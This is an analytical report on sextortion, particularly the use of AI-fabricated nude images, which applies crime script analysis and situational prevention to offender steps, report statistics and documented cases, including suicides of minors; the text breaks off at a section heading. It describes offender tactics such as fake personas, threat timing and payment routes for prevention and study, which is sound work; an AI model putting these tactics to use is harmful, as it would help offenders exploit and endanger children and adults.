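# Generated images in sextortion: where they enter the crime and which measures disrupt it

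## What is sextortion, and what does a crime script add?

Sextortion is blackmail in which an offender threatens to release a sexual image of the victim, usually to people the victim knows, unless the victim meets a demand. The image may be a photograph that the victim took and sent, or one that the offender stole. It may also be a fabricated image, which is a sexual picture of a real person, made wholly or partly by software, that shows something that never happened.

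Not every official definition of sextortion covers fabricated images. The FBI's warning to parents, reprinted in Manning Live's *FBI warns about extortion of minors*, describes an offender who coerces a minor to create and send explicit material and then threatens to release it. A child who sent nothing falls outside that description. *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a leaflet from NCJTC, a US training centre for police, uses wider wording that covers images that are "real, stolen, or AI-generated".

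### What offenders demand, and from whom

In financial sextortion, offenders demand money, gift cards or other items of value. Other offenders demand more sexual images or sexual acts. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (2025) draws on earlier research and lists money, further intimate material and sexual contact as the typical demands.

The offender's demand partly predicts who the victim is. Offenders who want more images have typically targeted girls. According to WTOP's *FBI reports big rise in ‘sextortion’* (2024), the FBI is seeing more overseas criminals who demand money, and they tend to target teenage boys. The bureau says victims are typically 14 to 17, but that any child can become one.

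FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), a joint investigation with the Associated Press (AP), describes one such case. A teenage boy sent a nude photo to someone he thought was a girl. The blackmailer threatened to post it to his family, friends and boss. The boy paid $500, but the demands continued. Reporters later found the blackmailer, a Nigerian student in his early twenties.

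Adults are victims too. Policing Insight reported a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 14.5% of adults had experienced sextortion and 4.8% admitted doing it to someone else. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, received more than 3,300 reports in 2025. Males made 86% of them, and men aged 18 to 24 made 42%.

Surveys of teenagers show a more even split between the sexes. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research highlights nature of sexual extortion experiences among Australian adolescents* reports that 11% of 16- to 18-year-olds had experienced sextortion, with all genders equally likely to be victims. One in three victims had experienced it more than once. The even split is compatible with the FBI's account, because the survey covered sextortion in general, while the boys in the FBI's warning are the typical victims of financial sextortion.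 Reading only reports on financial sextortion would lead someone to underestimate how often girls are victims.

### What the report counts measure

The most quoted figures come from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline collects reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public and passes them to police. NCMEC began tracking financial sextortion in 2022. The totals below for the first two years come from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms enable Nigerian sextortion network targeting teens, report reveals*, those for the next two from NCMEC (2026), and the running total for 2026 from FRONTLINE.

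| Period | Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,731 |
| 2023 | 26,718 |
| 2024 | more than 36,000 |
| 2025 | more than 50,000 |
| 2026, by August | more than 40,000 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with 60,000 or more reports. The 2025 figure is equivalent to 137 reports a day. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 80,000 reports of sextortion of every kind that year, so financial cases probably make up more than half. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who took their own lives after financial sextortion.

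In police data, the number of sextortion reports is close to the number of victims. Fredly (2024) cites more than 13,000 reports to the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations between October 2021 and March 2023, which involved 12,600 victims. It is harder to estimate the number of victims from NCMEC's totals, because companies file most of the reports. A platform can file several reports about one offender, or a single report about an account that threatened many children. In 2025 NCMEC's CyberTipline received only about 5,700 reports directly from victims, covering all forms of child exploitation. Even if all of them had concerned financial sextortion, they would have made up about a ninth of that year's financial sextortion reports.

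The totals therefore depend heavily on what platforms can see and what the law requires them to report. Five companies filed more than three quarters of all company reports in 2025. The REPORT Act, a US law of 2024, required platforms for the first time to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, the category that includes sextortion. Such a duty can greatly increase the number of reports. NCMEC's *The work never stops* gives 8,480 trafficking reports from platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, a twelvefold rise that is very unlikely to reflect an equal rise in trafficking itself.

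End-to-end encryption has the opposite effect, because only the sender and receiver can read a message, so the platform has nothing to report. NCMEC partly blames the spread of encryption for a 19% drop in reports in 2024, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). NCMEC also says offenders are moving conversations to private and encrypted apps more quickly than before.

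The growth is probably real, but the yearly totals are a poor guide to its speed. The jump from 2022 to 2023 came before the REPORT Act, but it also came just after NCMEC opened the category, when companies and families were still learning to use it. Better evidence comes from researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University, cited by FRONTLINE, who found that the share of US middle and high school students who say they have been victims tripled in a decade to nearly 15%, or millions of students. That figure covers every kind of sextortion at any point in a student's life, so it can't be compared directly with one year of reports of financial sextortion, but it does suggest that most cases never reach a tipline. The yearly totals also count real and fabricated images together, so they can't show how common fabricated images are.

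### How software fabricates a nude

An image generator is a model trained on a very large number of captioned pictures to match visual patterns with words. Many generators start with random noise and remove it in small steps until the picture fits the request. They can also edit an existing photograph, keeping parts of it, such as the face and the room, and filling in the rest. Fabricated nudes are made this way. The photograph doesn't show the body under the clothes, so the software fills in a body typical of its training pictures.

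Prevention depends a good deal on who controls the software. With a company-run model, every request and picture passes through the developer's servers, so the company can refuse a request, check the result or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own computer. Its developer may have built in safeguards, but users can alter the files, and the developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

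A nudify service is a ready-made website, app or bot that uses a model to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fabricated nude. Using one takes no skill. NCMEC is tracking cases across the United States in which children's classmates have used such apps. Unlike a file on a private computer, a service has to be somewhere people can find it and, if it charges, has to collect payment, so other companies have some power to restrict it.

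### Crime scripts

This software is only a small part of a sextortion scheme. The offender still has to reach a victim, make a threat the victim believes and collect the money. Criminologists use crime scripts to see how a change in one part affects the whole. A crime script is a step-by-step account of how offenders carry out one type of crime, from preparation to aftermath.

The method dates from 1994, when Derek Cornish borrowed the idea from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had used "scripts" to describe what people know about everyday routines. Their favourite example was a restaurant, where a customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Earlier steps make later ones possible. Fast-food restaurants and cafeterias have their own versions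 of the routine, which Schank and Abelson called tracks.

Cornish's complaint was that people who design prevention had worked from fragments. Police who deal with car theft, for instance, attend closely to how thieves disguise stolen cars, because that helps detection, and less to what might have stopped the theft. He proposed a standard sequence of scenes for the analyst to fill in for each crime. A scene that stays empty marks something nobody has yet found out. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, a guide for police analysts, sets out his script for joyriding with possible responses beside each step. In shortened form:

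| Stage | What the joyrider does | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets tools, finds a companion | Controls on the sale of duplicate keys |
| Entering the setting | Goes into a car park | Barriers, attendants, fewer entrances |
| Enabling conditions | Loiters without drawing notice | Cameras, patrols |
| Selecting the target | Passes over cars with alarms, picks another | Visible protection on tempting cars |
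| Completing the theft | Gets in and starts the engine | Alarm, engine immobiliser |
| Leaving the setting | Drives out | Attendants, exit barriers |
| Aftermath | Drives around, abandons the car | Vehicle tracking, a watch on dumping sites |

Most people would call only the fifth row the crime. The other six offer as many places to intervene.

Cornish wanted scripts to be narrow. Someone who takes a car for an evening's fun and someone who takes it for export are both car thieves, but they want different cars and do different things with them afterwards, so a measure that frustrates one may not affect the other. The same holds for sextortion. *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse*, a study of 18 New Zealand offenders who had abused current or former partners, found three tracks in the court records, one of which led through threats and sextortion to the release of the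 images. A former partner does not need a fake profile or time to win a stranger's trust, so blocking fake accounts would not stop him.

Sextortion with a real image and sextortion with a fabricated one are also separate tracks. They differ in how the offender obtains the image, but can share the same steps for the threat and the payment. A safeguard in an image model can therefore affect only the track that uses the model, while an obstacle to payment can affect both. Researchers have few existing scripts to build on here. A review of 105 crime scripts published between 1994 and 2018, which the New Zealand study cites, counted fewer for sexual offences than for any other type of crime.

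Cornish stressed that scripts are flexible. Offenders face victims who resist and locks that hold, and experienced offenders keep alternatives ready. Schank and Abelson thought that scripts grow mainly as people overcome obstacles. This is awkward for prevention, because each new measure is an obstacle that could lead offenders to extend their scripts.

### Situational prevention

The responses in the joyriding table are examples of situational prevention, an approach the criminologist Ronald Clarke did much to develop. It changes the opportunities for a crime rather than the offender's character or upbringing, so nobody has to identify the offender first. Critics object that it ignores the root causes of crime and can threaten civil liberties. The threat to civil liberties is a serious concern when the measures affect people's private messages.

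Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, sorted the approach into 25 techniques under five aims. The examples here are from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*:

- Raise the effort: steering locks, entry phones.
- Raise the risk: burglar alarms, better street lighting.
- Cut the reward: removable car radios, ink tags on clothes in shops.
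- Cut provocation: efficient queues, separate enclosures for rival football fans.
- Remove excuses: signs reading "Shoplifting is stealing".

"Risk" in this list means the risk of getting caught. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* explains that the approach leaves out punishment because offenders can do a lot to avoid capture but little about their sentence once they are caught, so they focus on avoiding capture.

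Cornish and Clarke added provocation to the list late and with some reluctance, after Richard Wortley argued that situations can create a motive as well as an opportunity, through crowding, frustration or pressure from others. They thought provocation mattered mainly for beginners and for people stuck in places such as prisons, whereas committed offenders weigh effort, risk and reward. People who live off financial sextortion look more like committed offenders, which is a reason to expect most from the first three aims. The match is imperfect, though. The student in Lagos told the AP that scamming "is not good" and that "as a man, you have to make money", which is the kind of excuse the fifth aim addresses.

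### Coverage, block rate and substitution rate

Car theft also shows what happens after a measure takes effect. An engine immobiliser keeps a car from starting without the right electronic key. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars, and *The engine immobiliser* (2015) estimates that this reduced car theft by about 40%, after accounting for thieves who switched to cars without them. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros.

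Immobilisers had a limited effect at first because thieves switched to older, unprotected cars, according to Russell Webster's blog summary of research by Nick Morgan and colleagues. Criminologists call this displacement: offenders move to another method, place, tool or victim when a measure blocks the first. Thefts fell steeply once most cars had immobilisers.

Three rates describe how far a measure gets. Coverage is the share of all cases that pass through the step it targets. The block rate is the share of those cases that it stops. The substitution rate is the share of the stopped cases that succeed by another route. Together they give the share of all cases that the measure prevents:

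cases prevented = coverage × block rate × (1 − substitution rate)

With invented figures, 0.50 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.30, or 30 cases in every 100.

The formula only counts cases, so it needs some care in use. If an offender gives up on one boy and extorts another instead, that counts as substitution, even though the first boy is safe. The rates also change as offenders learn to avoid a blocked step. Fewer cases then pass through that step, so last year's coverage overstates this year's. The formula treats all cases equally, though a threat that a teenager ignores does far less harm than one that leads to months of payments. It can understate a measure's effect, because it leaves out the "diffusion of benefits" that Cornish mentions, in which a measure reduces crimes it never targeted.

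## What steps does a sextortion scheme follow when the images are real?

A measure can have high coverage only if most offenders go through the step it targets. Some steps of a sextortion scheme, such as the threat, are essential, but offenders can skip or replace others. Telling these apart requires a full script of the crime as offenders commit it with real photographs and videos.

Researchers have reconstructed the steps of the scheme from victims' reports, police files, court records and news stories. Each source covers some steps better than others. Victims, for example, know how the offender approached them and what he demanded, but seldom who he was.

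### The financial script

The largest collection of victims' accounts comes from Scam Survivors, an online support forum for victims of fraud. *Online sextortion* (Edwards and Hollely, 2023) analyses 23,705 anonymous reports that victims made there between 2013 and mid-2023. Victims could skip questions on the form, so the percentages are based on different numbers of answers. *Seksuel afpresning på digitale platforme* (Rasmussen and Poulsen, 2026), a Danish master's thesis, analyses 334 newer police reports and NCMEC notifications, all about financial sextortion.

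The offender first prepares a false identity, usually that of a young woman. In the Scam Survivors reports, 88% of the offender names that indicated a gender were female, and the offenders' average apparent age was 23. The names to which victims had to send money were more evenly split, 42% male and 38% female. Some payees may only have been intermediaries, but the gap suggests that many of the offenders posing as young women were men.

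Few offenders seem to choose victims carefully. The student in Lagos whom FRONTLINE and the AP interviewed followed hundreds of foreign men and boys on TikTok. He estimated that about ten of every 50 followed him back and that five of those were willing to chat (Ogunsemore, 2026, *Yahoo boy poses as woman to blackmail, extort Canadian teenager*). Targets largely select themselves by replying, and the others take the offender almost no effort. Offenders made the first contact in 81% of the Scam Survivors reports that included this information.

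The places where offenders meet victims have changed. Over the whole decade, Facebook accounted for 37% and ChatRoulette, a site that pairs strangers for video chat, for 11%. In the 517 reports since the start of 2022, Instagram led with 23%, and Facebook fell to 11%.

The offender then usually moves the conversation elsewhere. About three quarters of the Scam Survivors reports named a second location, though sometimes this was only another part of the same site. Skype accounted for 63% of these moves, because it dominated video calling and offenders at the time wanted to record victims on camera. Since 2022, no platform has accounted for more than 19%. Moving can also prevent a platform from monitoring the conversation, as when the student in Lagos moved his Canadian victim from TikTok to an encrypted messaging app.

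Offenders get the image mainly by persuasion. Rasmussen and Poulsen found that hacking and image manipulation played a much smaller part in the Danish cases. The Canadian boy sent his photograph after the student sent him a nude picture copied from the internet.

The threat can follow within minutes. In the Australian survey of teenagers, 45.9% were threatened within a day of first contact. The BBC reported in 2025 on a 16-year-old in Missouri who took his own life 90 minutes after the first message. Offenders usually threaten to show the image to people the victim knows, so a visible list of friends and relatives helps them. Edwards and Hollely think this is partly why Facebook was so useful to offenders. In the Danish cases, offenders also set deadlines, demanded constant contact and exaggerated what exposure would do, tactics that leave a victim less time to think or ask for help.

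Some offenders used to upload the victim's video to a public site to prove that they had it, but this practice has almost disappeared. YouTube was named in 57% of the Scam Survivors answers on this point. Since 2022 only two reports have named a hosting site, possibly because offenders can now show the video in the chat. A measure aimed at video sites would now reach hardly any cases, though it would once have reached a fair number.

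Most demands are modest, which fits a crime that relies on volume. The median demand in the Scam Survivors reports was $700, and half were between $400 and $2,000. Offenders asked for payment through Western Union in 74% of all the reports. Since 2022, they have asked for Western Union and PayPal equally often, in 26% of reports each.

Edwards and Hollely couldn't tell how many victims paid, because the form had no question about payment. Victims paid in 30% of the Danish cases. For *Financial sextortion*, the US child protection organisation Thorn analysed reports made to NCMEC. Of those with information on the harm to the victim, 38% mentioned a payment. If these figures are typical, most threats earn the offender nothing, which gives him a reason to keep contacting new people.

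Threats often continue after a victim pays. In Thorn's analysis, 27% of the victims who mentioned paying also described further demands. The true share is probably higher, because a report can leave out what happened later. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by Thorn, found that threats continued for the large majority of those who paid.

The end of the scheme is harder to trace because victims who block the offender may never learn what he did next. The Canadian teenager says he paid close to $2,000, while the student says he received a few hundred. The student sent more than 100 messages over 11 days, and the teenager stopped answering. The student told the AP that he never released the picture. Only his word supports this, but Wang and Pei (2026) note in *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data* that in many sextortion cases nobody publishes the images, because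 the offender wants control or gain and exposure brings neither.

The order of the steps can vary. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) draws on 50 earlier studies to build a script of online romance scams, in which an offender fakes a love affair to get money. The script has nine scenes: preparation, target selection, first contact, a move to private communication, grooming, the request for money, the payment, a "squeeze" and the aftermath. Sextortion happens during the squeeze, when the victim has often already paid for other reasons. Scammers also return to earlier scenes or change their approach depending on how the victim responds. Sextortion can therefore be a fallback for an offender who began with a different fraud.

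The script varies little with the victim's age. Rasmussen and Poulsen looked for variants with cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, and found three groups: minors on social media, adolescents on social media and adults on dating platforms. The groups overlapped a good deal, so a measure that works at a shared step should help both a boy of 15 and a man of 40.

### The people behind financial cases

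Many financial cases trace back to Nigeria, where people call online fraudsters Yahoo Boys, after the email service they used in the early 2000s. The student in Lagos is one of them. According to FRONTLINE, he was also a barbershop apprentice and had learned from friends how to blackmail foreigners. He said he needed the money for school fees and rent. More than 90% of Nigerian workers have no stable, formal job, and according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel, many Yahoo Boys see scamming as temporary work until they finish university or can afford to start something legitimate.

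The student promised to stop, but about a year later he had joined a group of other scammers at his university. Groups like this make it easier to start scamming and harder to quit. In "Hustle Kingdoms", young men live and work together under an experienced scammer who takes a cut of what they earn. The BBC filmed one in Makoko, a poor district of Lagos, where a dozen men sat with laptops and phones and exchanged fake profiles and the names of new victims. Mentors recruit boys as young as their early teens and may use debts to keep them from leaving.

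Ola, another man the BBC met, worked alone. He contacted hundreds of people a day and could not believe that a British or American teenager might be unable to pay.

Scammers differ in their attitudes to sextortion. A criminologist at Lagos State University told the AP that Yahoo Boys feel pride rather than shame. But the leader of the Makoko group told the BBC that his men mostly ran romance scams and that only people with a "black heart" did sextortion. He was speaking on camera and had an obvious reason to distance himself from it. If the disapproval is real, some scammers who could switch to sextortion choose not to, and some who practise it could return to other frauds.

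Criminal groups in Southeast Asia also run sextortion schemes. FRONTLINE reports that the charity International Justice Mission traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Rasmussen and Poulsen add that such compounds recruit some workers with false job advertisements, then lock them up and force them to commit fraud. Some of the people sending the threats may therefore be victims of forced labour.

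This information comes from journalists, charities and police, and the interviews are with the few offenders who agreed to talk. These sources are good evidence of how people enter the work, but they can't show what share of offenders work alone, in groups or under coercion.

### When the demand is sexual

Offenders who want sexual images or acts move more slowly, and they prefer girls. MSUToday (2020) describes a study of 152 offenders by Roberta Liggett O'Malley and Thomas Holt, in which victims of sextortion were overwhelmingly minors and female, but offenders who wanted money almost always targeted men. Men were less likely to go to the police, but they weren't harassed for as long as minors were.

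*Minor-focused sextortion by adult strangers* (O'Malley, Holt and colleagues, 2023) later used 130 cases from news reports and court documents to divide the sextortion of children by adult strangers into five stages: preparation, entry, instrumental actions (the steps that make the crime possible), the crime itself and exit. The most common demands on children in such cases are to produce more sexual images, abuse another child living nearby, or meet the offender for sexual activity.

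Offenders spend much of the early part of the scheme building trust. The US Department of Justice's *Sextortion, Crowdsourcing, Enticement, and Coercion* (2023) describes offenders who pick out a minor, offer support and attention, become a friend and collect personal information. An offender who wants money can skip most of this because he needs only one image and one payment.

The later steps also depend on what the offender demands. A payment gives a financial offender no new material for threats. When an offender demands images, each one the child sends gives him material for the next threat. Repeated demands are the purpose of this kind of scheme, and the child can remain under his control for as long as the threats work.

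Some offenders who aren't seeking money also work in organised groups. *Five Forms of Coerced “Self-Produced” Child Sexual Exploitation Material*, a review of research, describes online groups that divide up the tasks of sextorting children. In some of them, a member can ask the others to target a particular child.

Partners and former partners follow a shorter script. The New Zealand study, *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse*, is based on 19 court transcripts. All but one of its offenders were men, and in 17 of the 18 cases the victim or the offender had taken the images with consent, so the offender usually had them before the crime began. The script has eight stages. In the sextortion track, the first four only cover the offender's steps from a confrontation, often after a break-up, to choosing which images to use and who should see them. The last four are the threat,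 the victim's response, the time the images stay online and the offender's attempts to control or conceal what happened.

These offenders may want money or sex, but some want contact, or power over whom the victim sees. Releasing the images matters more to them than to a stranger who wants money. The court records contain 16 instances of release, most of them soon after the break-up. Some offenders released images without making a threat first, which is abuse but not sextortion. One did so after learning that the victim had gotten images taken down.

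### Where the studies disagree

Sources disagree most sharply over whether most offenders are strangers. Michigan State University's *Exposed and Exploited* (2025) calls this a misconception and says that offenders are most often partners, friends or other people the victim knows offline, while police and tiplines describe foreign criminals. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology, the answer tends to depend on the type of data, with several surveys of young people finding mainly current or former partners, and studies of tiplines, court documents and online posts more often finding people the victim met online.

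Surveys and reports can both be right because they collect different cases. A survey can pick up a threat from a boyfriend that nobody reported. Scam Survivors, an anti-fraud forum, has more than 19,000 reports with a financial motive and 25 with a sexual one. In Denmark, financial cases made up 88% of sextortion reports to police in 2025. Fake profiles therefore look nearly universal in reports and much less common in surveys, so a measure against them would seem to cover a much larger share of reported cases than of surveyed ones.

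Financial offenders are less prominent in court records. Wang and Pei collected 111 US federal cases and used an algorithm to sort the offenders into four groups by 17 characteristics. Only one group consisted of financial offenders, and they targeted adults. The others were offenders who sought sexual images of minors, technically skilled offenders who coerced minors, and offenders who moved from online threats against adults to exploiting them in person. Prosecutors can more easily charge someone in their own country than someone abroad, so court cases very likely understate how common financial sextortion is.

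The sources also place financial offenders in different countries. Of the payment addresses in the Scam Survivors reports, 48% were in the Philippines, rising to 63% since 2022. WeProtect Global Alliance's *A web of deceit* (2024), a paper on child victims, cites research that attributes the recent rise in sextortion to the Yahoo Boys of West Africa. Payment method probably explains part of the difference. A money transfer goes to a named person in a named place, but a gift card has no address, so the figures leave out offenders who take gift cards, as the student did. Edwards and Hollely also think Scam Survivors may discourage victims under 18 from reporting by warning that it refuses to help people who knowingly had sexual conversations with a minor.

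How quickly offenders turn to blackmail tends to differ by the victim's sex. *Sextortion*, a 2024 review of research, describes a study of 258 romance fraud reports in Australia. Offenders quickly moved conversations with men somewhere suited to intimate chat and blackmailed them as soon as they had an image, mostly for money. Women had more often shared images within an established relationship. Because these were all fraud reports, they are weak evidence about girls whom strangers coerce for images.

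### Which steps an offender can do without

A step is necessary if the scheme fails without it. The grading below is an inference from the studies' accounts.

| Step | Stranger who wants money | Stranger who wants images or sexual acts | Current or former partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Necessary in nearly all cases | Usual | Not needed |
| Choice of target | Optional: mass contact replaces it | Necessary | Not needed |
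| First contact | Necessary | Necessary | Already made |
| Move to a private channel | Optional but common | Optional | Not needed |
| Obtaining an image | Necessary | Necessary | Usually done before the crime |
| Threat and demand | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Payment or compliance | Necessary for gain | Necessary for gain | Necessary for gain |
| Repeated demands | Optional but common | Usually the purpose | Optional |
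| Release | Optional | Optional | Optional, but a common outcome |

The offender needs a payment for the scheme to succeed, but the scheme can harm the victim whether or not they pay. The boy in Missouri died before repeated payments could begin, so a measure that stops payments can come too late for the victim.

"Necessary" also needs a qualification in the row on obtaining an image. Edwards and Hollely mention a further type of offender who has no image, sends threats by bulk email without any evidence, and collects payments in cryptocurrency. O'Malley told MSUToday that sextortion works because uncertainty and fear lead victims to comply when they might otherwise call the offender's bluff. The offender needs the victim to believe that a damaging image exists and that other people will see it, and usually creates that belief with a real photograph.

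## At which steps do generated images enter?

In a scheme with real images, the offender spends most of his time getting the image. Software that fabricates one can spare him that work. It can also help him earlier, to create a convincing false identity, and later, to strengthen the threat or get real images of the victim. Police and researchers have documented some of these uses, but others appear mainly in warnings.

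In its June 2023 notice, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, the FBI reported that more sextortion victims were describing fake images or videos. Offenders had made them from social media posts, pictures the victim supplied on request, or recordings of video chats, and then demanded money or real sexual images. The FBI gave no numbers and described no individual case. The notice's definition of sextortion, like the one in the FBI's warning to parents, still left these victims out.

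### A generated persona

A financial offender needs pictures of an attractive person for his false profile, and these were already easy to get before image generators existed. According to an indictment announced by the U.S. Department of Justice, a group that targeted a teenager in North Dakota took a woman's public photographs from the internet and used them for a Facebook account in an invented name. A generated face would have saved the group a few minutes. It might also weaken the common safety advice to check whether a new friend's profile picture appears elsewhere under another name.

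The best evidence on generated personas comes from other kinds of fraud. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found lively discussion of how generative AI was changing romance fraud. Forum members also discussed a trade in which a seller poses as the woman in a set of sexual pictures and charges men for them. They thought AI's effects on the wider market mattered as much as its use in their own schemes. The study found no real discussion of anyone successfully using generated video or voices for commercial fraud, and concluded that some of the tools could be useful to fraudsters, though not necessarily transformative. Forums are an imperfect source because offenders have little reason to advertise a profitable method.

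Generated images could also serve as the persona's own sexual pictures. The student in Lagos copied his from the internet, so generated ones would again replace something free. With children, the purpose can be different. The paper *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites reports that offenders show children fabricated explicit images to make them less sensitive to sexual content.

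The evidence for both uses of a generated persona in sextortion comes from warnings and forum discussion, not documented cases. With either use, offenders still have to talk to the victim, get an image, find people they can threaten to send it to and collect the money. A measure that stopped every generated profile picture would probably prevent few cases, because offenders could go back to stolen photographs.

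### A fabricated nude in place of a real one

Fabrication makes the most difference at the step of obtaining an image. Singapore has had several waves of threats in which offenders apparently had no earlier contact with their victims. In March and April 2024, police there received more than 170 reports of extortion letters sent by post. Each letter contained an obscene picture of a couple in which the offenders had replaced one face with the victim's, taken from a public photograph. The offenders told victims to write to an email address. One 50-year-old did so and lost $20,000, according to the Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024). The police did not mention AI, and the offenders could have made these pictures with ordinary editing software.

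In a second wave that November, more than 100 people and mailboxes at over 30 government agencies received emails demanding 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar. Every email had the same text and the same supposed video still, with only the face changed, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024). The faces seemed to come from public sources such as LinkedIn. Police believed that the offenders had found the work email addresses in public sources too, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory on Extortionary Emails* (2024). Nobody had reported losing money by 28 November. Chiu and Lim (2024), in *Singaporean ministers among over 100 victims of blackmail over deepfake images*, quote a minister who said that some victims of similar scams earlier in the year had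 paid.

Some offenders have asked for a reply instead of money. In at least three Singapore cases since March 2026, the sender threatened to put fabricated sexual images online and send them to the victim's workplace unless the victim answered the email, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Harrassment Emails Involving Digitally Modified Images* (2026). The sender may have planned to demand money once the victim answered, but a reply can also be the whole aim. Police in Michigan say a man sent an influencer an album of AI-generated nudes of herself and threatened to post them if she didn't respond (FOX 2 Detroit, *Oakland County man charged after making AI porn of influencer*).

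Offenders can also demand money from someone who isn't in the pictures. In late 2025, blackmailers took photographs of pupils from a British secondary school's website, used AI to turn them into sexual images, and sent these to the school with a demand for money. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove online child sexual abuse images, confirmed that about 150 of the pictures were illegal, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety* (2026). The centre says such incidents do not yet appear to be widespread. The IWF knows of other British cases involving manipulated photographs from school websites or social media accounts, according to PetaPixel's *UK Schools Told to Remove Children’s Photos* (2026).

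A school is an unusual target because it has a public address and one budget, and is responsible for hundreds of children. The offender doesn't need to befriend any of them or find out who their friends are. Knowing that the pictures are fake also helps the school little, because it has a duty to protect its pupils and the images are illegal whether or not anyone believes them.

Teenagers have also received fabricated images. Eli Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, died by suicide in February 2025. Investigators found on his phone that someone had sent him AI-generated images of himself, some sexually explicit, and demanded $3,000. WPLN's *Suicide of Kentucky teen investigated as financial sextortion* reports that he sent $50, that the offender told him it wasn't enough, and that he had asked his best friend that night to lend him money. His parents learned of the threats only when they found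 the messages on his phone, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. In the first half of 2026, a UK helpline received 420 reports from under-18s that involved suspected fakes, though not all of them involved blackmail (Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026)).

Heacock's case shows the limits of advising teenagers not to send nude pictures. Until recently, a teenager who never sent one was fairly safe from financial sextortion by strangers. The advice still protects against sextortion that uses real images, but it can't protect someone whose ordinary photographs are public from sextortion that uses generated ones.

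### Fabrication after contact

Some offenders still talk with the victim before demanding money. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held in June 2024 with 25 adults in Australia. Ten had made or altered sexual images of someone without consent, and 15 had experienced this. Four of the 15 victims faced demands for money. All four had first met the offender online and had non-sexual interactions with him or her.

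One victim, whom the researchers call Zainab, had a friendly video call with a woman she had met on Facebook. Afterwards she received fabricated sexual images and videos of herself, with a threat to send them to her Facebook friends. Another, whom they call Lincoln, had a Skype call with someone who pressed him to undress. He refused, ended the call and blocked the caller. The offender then found a shirtless photograph on his Facebook page, used it to make a fake nude and demanded money. Lincoln did not pay, and the offender sent the picture to at least one of his friends.

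Lincoln's case looks like an ordinary sextortion attempt that failed. The offender tried to get real material and fabricated an image only when that didn't work. In such a case, the fabricated image replaces a step that the victim had blocked, so fabrication gives offenders a way around any measure that helps people refuse. Suppose a warning persuades half of all targets not to send a picture. If offenders then fabricate pictures of some of those people, the warning will prevent fewer cases than the number of refusals suggests.

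The conversation also gives the offender pictures to work from. Two of the three sources of pictures that the FBI listed in 2023 require some contact with the victim: photographs supplied on request and recordings of video chats. Zainab's offender could have used a video call, but the interviews don't show whether the images came from it.

### Altered images and demands for real ones

An offender who already has a sexual image can alter it to make it more damaging. He still has to get the original, so this removes no step from the script, but it can turn a mild picture into a serious threat. Flynn and colleagues interviewed a man who belonged to an online group that took a woman's sexual images from her subscription account and edited some of them to look more degrading. Up to 20 people took part, and he said they circulated the pictures among themselves and made no demand. His account is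 therefore not evidence that the technique is used in sextortion. The evidence for that use is a general statement in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that extortion may involve synthetic material, real material or a mixture.

A victim may find a mixture of real and fake material harder to deny than a complete fabrication, because she can't simply tell her family that it's fake and has to explain which part is true. Taylor, another of the interviewed victims, learned from messages she received at work that someone had opened an account in her name. The account combined her own pictures with images of her face on another woman's naked body.

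An offender can also threaten a victim with a fabricated image to get real ones, which lets him skip the slow work of winning the victim's trust. Once the victim sends a real picture, the offender no longer needs the fake. He has a stronger threat and can begin the usual cycle of threats and further demands.

The best documented case involves adults. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with real and AI-generated nude images of them. He also demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate explicit images he had made of their daughters if they refused. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, as the Meigs Independent Press reported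 in *Columbus man sentenced to 15 years for cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

The evidence is thinner for children. The FBI based its 2023 statement on reports from victims, including minors, but published no cases in which a child sent real images because of a fake one. The paper on AI-generated abuse material describes the same danger but relies mostly on warnings and reports by other organisations. The method is plausible because it combines two things offenders already do, but nobody has shown how often it works on children.

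### Can one photograph replace the first phase?

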